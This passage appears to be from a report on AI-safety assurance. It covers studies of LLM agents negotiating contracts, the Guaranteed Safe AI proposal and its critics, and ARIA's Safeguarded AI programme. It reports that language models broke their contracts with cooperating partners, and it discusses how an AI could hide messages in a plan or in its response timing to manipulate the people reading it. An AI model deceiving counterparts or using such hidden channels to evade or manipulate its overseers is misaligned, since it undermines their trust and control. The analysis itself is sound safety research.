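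On boards where only one player needed help, program-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is the opposite of the theorem's prediction for a proposer with all the bargaining power. A third version, closer to the transfers of Christoffersen and colleagues, let players promise each other part of their final points. It often produced one-sided deals, and in 39 percent of games on the unequal boards only one player stood to receive any points. The evidence is limited because most models had only one run per board and none of the strongest models of 2026 were tested.

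Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed automatic enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices change and food spoils. They count a strategy as compliant if it meets the contract's terms with probability at least 1 − ε, because bad luck can make even an honest supplier fall short.

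The language models often left the contracts incomplete, adding clauses for contingencies only when prompted. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The models also broke their contracts in 16 to 90 percent of episodes when the other party was cooperating, even when compliance was easy. Telling them not to defect, or describing institutional incentives against it, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the models then earned significantly less. Sajja and colleagues conclude that trustworthy contracting between agents may need institutions that reward cooperation. Describing such an institution in a prompt cannot replace it when the agent's owner writes the prompt and profits from the breach.

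## Guaranteed Safe AI and the dispute over specifying harm

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to let a powerful AI system act only after a program has checked the likely consequences against a mathematical description of the world. The family's travel contract covered one agent and a few tools, but the proposal's supporters want similar assurance for systems that could do serious damage in many ways, including systems more intelligent than people.

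Seventeen researchers, including Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, set out the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

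The proposal has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. If an AI plans tomorrow's electricity supply, for example, the world model describes how demand, weather and equipment failures may affect the grid under any plan. The safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, for instance by requiring that no transmission line overloads. The verifier checks whether the AI's plan meets the specification in the world model and issues a certificate that others can audit. In contract terms, the world model supplies the assumption and the specification supplies the guarantee.

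Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should include every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes rather than underestimate it.

### What a bound on the probability of harm means

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model can be a single description, a set of alternatives or a probability distribution over them. A specification can be a narrow rule, like the one about transmission lines, or a general ban on harming people. The general ban needs formal definitions of harm and of causing harm. Researchers have proposed some, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise.

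Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen, distinguished three grades of proof in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). Applied to the grid, they would be:

| Kind of proof | What it establishes in the world model |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | No line overloads under this plan. |
| Proven bound | The probability of an overload is at most 1 percent. |
| Proof of convergence | The current estimate is 1 percent, and with unlimited computing time it would settle on a valid bound. |

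Proven bounds correspond to levels 8 and 9 on the paper's scale for verifiers, and converging estimates to levels 6 and 7. A converging estimate can be badly wrong when someone has to act on it, because the computation may not yet have accounted for a rare way the grid could fail.

A proven bound also depends on how the world model treats uncertainty. Suppose the hourly chance of an overload is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, depending on the condition of an old transformer, and the hours are independent of each other. Over 100 hours, the chance of at least one overload is 1.0 percent or 9.5 percent. Engineers who consider both conditions equally likely can average the two and get 5.3 percent. If they have no basis for assigning probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the verifier has to use 9.5 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds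 of uncertainty.

Either figure holds only inside the world model. Let p be the proven bound, and let q be the probability that the world model has left out something important. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + q.

More computing power or a better prover can reduce p, but neither reduces q. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the total is still about one in a hundred. Much of the dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI is about whether anyone can make q small, or even estimate it.

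### Why the AI can remain a black box

The verifier examines what the AI proposes to do, so nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at it. The Airlock relied on the same separation. Ammann agrees with critics that the weights of large models are intractable, but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI requires no proofs about them. However, if the AI's output is itself a neural network, such as a controller for the grid, the verifier must analyse that network. Such a controller would need to be far smaller than a language model, or designed to be easy to verify.

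A capable AI might also hide a message in a plan that meets every requirement, perhaps to manipulate whoever reads it. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,023 plans are acceptable, the AI can convey ten bits by choosing one of them or declining.

This meets the objection for problems with a unique answer, but most planning problems have many acceptable answers, and proving that a plan is the single best one can be much harder than proving it safe. When uniqueness isn't achievable, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can carry. One reader of her post pointed out that an AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer.

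### The claim that only proofs suffice

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, also among the seventeen, had gone further in a 2023 paper whose title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They reason that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has flaws, which a sufficiently powerful AI will find and exploit. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) therefore envisages AI replacing much of the world's software and hardware with verified versions and redesigning money, voting and contracts. The paper by all seventeen is more cautious and accepts that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees, such as extracting an understandable policy from a network.

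Most unverified systems plausibly have flaws, but the claim that only proofs suffice also requires the proofs to cover every level an attacker can reach. Omohundro's example of the Rowhammer attack shows how hard this is. In many memory chips, a program that reads certain rows very often can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about software that assumes the memory keeps its contents does not cover this attack. Omohundro would extend the formal model to the chip's electromagnetic behaviour and materials. An attacker might then interfere with the manufacture of those materials, and he wants to model that kind of threat too. For the most secure systems, he would prove security against anything that obeys the laws of physics.

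Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable contracts" are meant to build such protection into hardware. The device senses physical tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, so an attacker who opens it cannot extract its secrets. Omohundro has since argued that such devices could also solve social dilemmas, because they can constrain several parties at once and take account of costs to outsiders. For example, two companies might each be willing to limit the size of their AI training runs only if the other does too. If both used chips that block training runs above the agreed limit, neither would have to trust the other. The chips would make defection impossible rather than just unprofitable, as the payment contracts did in the prisoner's dilemma.

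The chips would still need a formal definition of the prohibited training run. A reader with experience of cryptography told Omohundro that cryptographers took decades to define much simpler concepts. He replied that people should start with infrastructure that resists specified classes of attack, and that simple verified hardware has to come before more ambitious contracts. That order is sensible, but it leaves the broad claim about controlling general intelligence with little support for now.

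### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has turned the relevant parts of the world into symbols. Structural engineers treat a bridge's calculated probability of failure as an estimate. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a formal tool checked the lander's software for certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 percent.

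He also argues that a model of the physical world needs detailed measurements of its starting state, which nobody can obtain for a human body or brain. He therefore expects no strong guarantees in the near term against most of the AI threats of greatest concern.

Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature is correct whether the actual value is 20 or 40. The shield for the water tank likewise needed only a range for the outflow. This largely answers the objection about measurements, because a proof can cover a range of starting states.

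It does not answer the objection that the range itself may be wrong. The tank's leak fell outside the range, and a range wide enough to include it left no state safe. A cautious model of a complicated system can likewise include so many possibilities that no useful action is provably safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, thinks this would happen. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be both correct and informative, and described the proposal as vaporware.

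Ammann points to a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned entirely in simulation. The engineers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, which shows that a simple model can be good enough for a difficult physical task. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error, so it isn't an example of a guarantee.

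She would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a backup controller if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed the guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee assumes the model is right, and a monitor can detect some of the cases in which it is wrong. The monitor helps only if the data diverge from the predictions early enough for the backup to prevent the harm.

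### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use, and says he likes formal verification. In his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds), he objects to what people claim it can do for AI safety. A developer who presents a proof relative to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches reality, so he thinks the proof only moves the problem. He would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining why it would or would not happen.

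In terms of the formula above, he is saying that the effort goes into p while the danger lies in q. Ammann replies that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that her approach at least writes them down where others can inspect them. This answers a critic who thinks other methods avoid such assumptions, but it does not show that writing a formal model finds more of the dangerous omissions than the same effort spent on threat modelling. Neither side cites a comparison.

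The two activities also overlap. Someone has to think of Rowhammer before it can go in a world model. Once it is there, a verifier can search for every program that triggers it, which isn't possible with only a list of threats. Formal modelling should therefore add most where people already know the main threats but cannot work through all their combinations.

### DNA synthesis from both sides

Both critics use the example of machines that make DNA to order, which an attacker could use to produce a virus. Dickson assumes that a guarantee requires predicting what a new sequence will do to people, and that a precise prediction requires simulating a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says proving DNA safe for humans would take something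 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he thinks the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list L of approved sequences, and the machine would have to satisfy

synthesise(s) → s ∈ L.

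This specification needs no biology, and engineers could plausibly prove that a machine's software meets it. They would also have to stop an attacker from bypassing the software, which is a harder problem, but a hardware one. The board would make the difficult judgements about biology instead. It would also have to consider combinations of sequences, because an attacker might order approved fragments and join them by hand. A list would also block any new sequence until the board approved it, and new sequences are often what researchers want.

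Ammann proposes a rule that could handle new sequences. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would compare each protein it encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could help the virus enter a cell. Each comparison covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 surface proteins to consider, this would take 90,000 small simulations instead of a single simulation of the whole body. The rule is deliberately too strict, and Ammann accepts that it would block some useful gene therapies.

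| Approach | What somebody must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict all effects | The sequence will not harm people. | Nobody knows how to do this. |
| Approved list | The sequence is on the list. | The board has to judge each sequence, and new ones are blocked until it does. |
| Test for cell entry | No protein in the virus can get it into a human cell. | The simulations must never miss a dangerous pair. |

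Ammann's method answers Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough, provided that infection is the only danger. A sequence could also encode a toxin, or someone could insert it into cells directly, as Dickson notes. Covering these dangers requires further rules, each of which may block more legitimate work. Ammann proposes that researchers prepare antibodies against the proteins the method flags, and that synthesis be forbidden only where no antibody is possible, but she says this is beyond current capabilities.

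Hatfield-Dodds had posed a similar test in 2024, asking what world model and specification for a biology lab would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent pandemics. Omohundro's list would allow that work only after a board had examined each sequence. Ammann's rule might block it, since research on defences can involve dangerous material. Both replies answer the claim that every guarantee about DNA requires a complete theory of biology, but neither answers Hatfield-Dodds's challenge.

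### Ammann's other replies

Dickson doubts that any guarantee about the physical world could last long. Ammann proposes approving an AI's plan for a limited period, then shutting the system down or switching it to a safe mode unless the next plan is approved in time. With a Simplex architecture, the verifier may only need to check two steps ahead that the backup controller could still recover. This answers Dickson's objection for a power grid or an aircraft with a reliable backup, but not for actions with delayed and irreversible effects, such as releasing an organism.

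Some critics object that no specification can capture what people mean by safety. Ammann answers that engineers don't need to specify everything people value. They can usually specify the regions that a system must avoid in one setting, which is easier. AI tools can look for gaps in a specification and show people its surprising consequences. She adds that people can inspect a written specification, whereas nobody can tell exactly how a list of principles used to train a language model affects its behaviour. These are good reasons to prefer explicit specifications, but a gap can remain between what a specification says and what people mean. The audit that found faults in half of CLEVER's references shows that this gap can be large even for short programs.

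Dickson also expects AI to help with proofs, but not soon enough with models and specifications, where he thinks the harder problems lie. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling much as they have sped up programming, with people checking the results. Agents have since written the Signal proofs in four weeks, which favours Ammann's view on speed. The researchers spent most of their own effort on the specifications, which gives some support to Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies.

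He also objects that nobody can tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Remote attestation in the Airlock serves this purpose for software, but hidden manufacturing faults remain a problem.

Ammann concedes much of the objection that the proposal misses the most serious risks. She does not think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The proposal also does not try to give an advanced AI good intentions. She wants to contain systems that could escape or manipulate people but could not discover new physical principles, and to use them for work such as managing grids and supply chains. Verified infrastructure would also be harder for other AI systems to attack.

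Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood settings when they argue that the proposal is feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge whether companies would accept the restrictions, since they would be tempted to use the AI directly for any task that didn't qualify.

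### A bet on a lock

One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested was a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. In an ordinary lock, the part that senses the shape of the key also checks it, so someone picking the lock can feel which pins are in the right position. Omohundro would use separate parts for sensing and checking, so that no information about the correct key is within the attacker's reach.

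Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet against it. Comments under the 2024 document confirm that he staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter, apparently Goldhaber. He wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design and built at least three working copies. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If somebody meets these terms, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock, and he loses if credible attempts fail.

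Nobody appears to have announced such a lock, and the bet has no published result. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started in the six months since the bet. At those stakes, the supporter needs a chance of about 9 percent to break even. If the deadline passes without such a lock, that will show that nobody built one in time despite enthusiasm for the idea, but it won't show that building one is impossible.

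The negotiation also raised a specification problem. One reader asked whether an electronic key that adjusts its own shape would count as a pick. Another said that defining "pick a lock" was a large part of the task, and suggested leaving the question to a trusted third party. The bettors named an arbiter for disputes.

### ARIA's original plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI research programme and appointed David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to direct it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned "gatekeeper" made from frontier AI models. Some models would help experts write a world model and specifications, and others would search for proofs. Further training would turn a powerful model into a controller that is easy to verify. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about weights applies to this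 last step, though it would not apply to checking a written plan.

Dalrymple divided the programme into three tracks, each of which was to challenge a sceptical claim:

| Track | Sceptical claim | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. | Expanded the track |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification would not be competitive. | Cancelled it before the main award |
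| Applications | Nobody would use such systems. | Dropped the second round for physical systems and moved to cybersecurity |

He hoped that success would change international politics. In his simplified model, each country would gain by restricting superhuman AI to systems with quantitative guarantees, as long as the others did the same. This would hold if the work needed to make unrestricted use safe took less than about 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime.

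The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications. One team studied drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models.

### The change of course

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part, but cancelled the competition for the money shortly before applications closed. In an interview published that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought ordinary AI development would probably supply many of the abilities the track was meant to create, and that he would more likely than not select no team. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why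 they did not stop at once, he agreed to do so.

A few months later, ARIA cancelled the applications track's second call for physical systems but let existing projects finish. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA), explains that the plan had assumed dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. The reasoning seems to be that a gatekeeper cannot protect the public from an AI that anyone can use without going through the gatekeeper.

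In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann and became a technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). In May Ammann published a second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). Under it, the £18 million goes instead to tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs for people to check. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient to attacks.

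Cybersecurity comes first. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA argues that defenders must secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one workable route, and that AI is making such routes easier to find. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. By November 2026, ARIA was providing £22 million for eight projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

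### What the change says about the dispute

Dalrymple explained the move to software by saying that software gives faster results and that AI was changing society sooner than expected. ARIA did not say that modelling physical systems had failed, and Ammann's thesis still lists grids, medical devices and supply chains as later targets. The critics could still see the move as a retreat, since they had always accepted that proofs work for software. Dickson had used the Mars lander to make this distinction between software and physical systems.

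ARIA's explanation for cancelling the machine-learning track also differs from what the critics predicted. They expected AI to be too slow to help, or verified AI to be uncompetitive, whereas ARIA concluded that general-purpose AI was improving too quickly for a separate effort to be worthwhile. Part of Dickson's warning is closer to ARIA's explanation. He had said that AI able to help with modelling might arrive only once the danger was present, and ARIA now cites dangerous AI as a reason for urgency.

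Hatfield-Dodds came closest to raising the gatekeeper problem when he argued that restricting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. ARIA's remarks about open availability and international agreement describe a related problem, in which the restricted version has to compete with an unrestricted one.

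An organisation may not state all its reasons for changing strategy, and the change is poor evidence about whether the original strategy would have worked. The programme has also dropped or postponed the work that would have tested the dispute most directly. Dalrymple had planned to show a learned controller with proven bounds outperforming uncertified ones in simulation, and then to put a system into production in an organisation. The programme no longer plans to fund the simulation work as a separate effort, and it has postponed physical deployment with no firm date. The remaining projects may still show how well experts can model a supply chain, for example.

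The new work follows some of Hatfield-Dodds's advice. ARIA's current funding call asks teams to prove security properties under clearly stated threat models, and a separate team will attack each verified system to find what the threat models and proofs missed. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs outside the verified code, so the attacks may provide the most informative results. Those results should arrive soon, since the programme ends in late 2027.

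### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A verifier can check whether the chance of a blackout is below 1 percent, but it can't determine whether 1 percent is acceptable. The same question came up with the braking rates in RSS. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications should encode society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. These criteria could take the form of a risk curve, which sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. For example, a society might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once in a hundred years, but one that kills a thousand only once in a hundred thousand years.

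People affected by the same system may want different curves. Suppose a grid operator can lower everyone's bills by running closer to capacity, but this raises the yearly chance of a long blackout from 0.1 to 1 percent. Most households might accept this, while people who depend on medical equipment at home might not. The second group would lose a majority vote. The two groups could instead agree to spend some of the savings on batteries for people with medical equipment, but the specification would then have to cover the batteries too.

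ARIA issued a £3.4 million call for research on such problems, focused on how the public could deliberate and decide on specifications, acceptable risks and criteria for success in a given application. It later announced six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy. The call is now closed, but the subject remains one of four parts of the tools track in the 2026 thesis. Ammann wants processes in which different groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical methods for combining their preferences when information about them is incomplete. She also asks what institutions would let people contest the results.

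Neither thesis reports a specification set through a public process, though this was always a research effort and ARIA did not promise the public a vote on its own projects. The move to cybersecurity makes such a process less pressing, since few people would object to requiring that attackers cannot take over a phone. Disagreements about acceptable risk would matter much more for the grids and clinical trials in the original plan. The programme has put off those applications, which would have shown whether public deliberation can produce a specification precise enough for a verifier.
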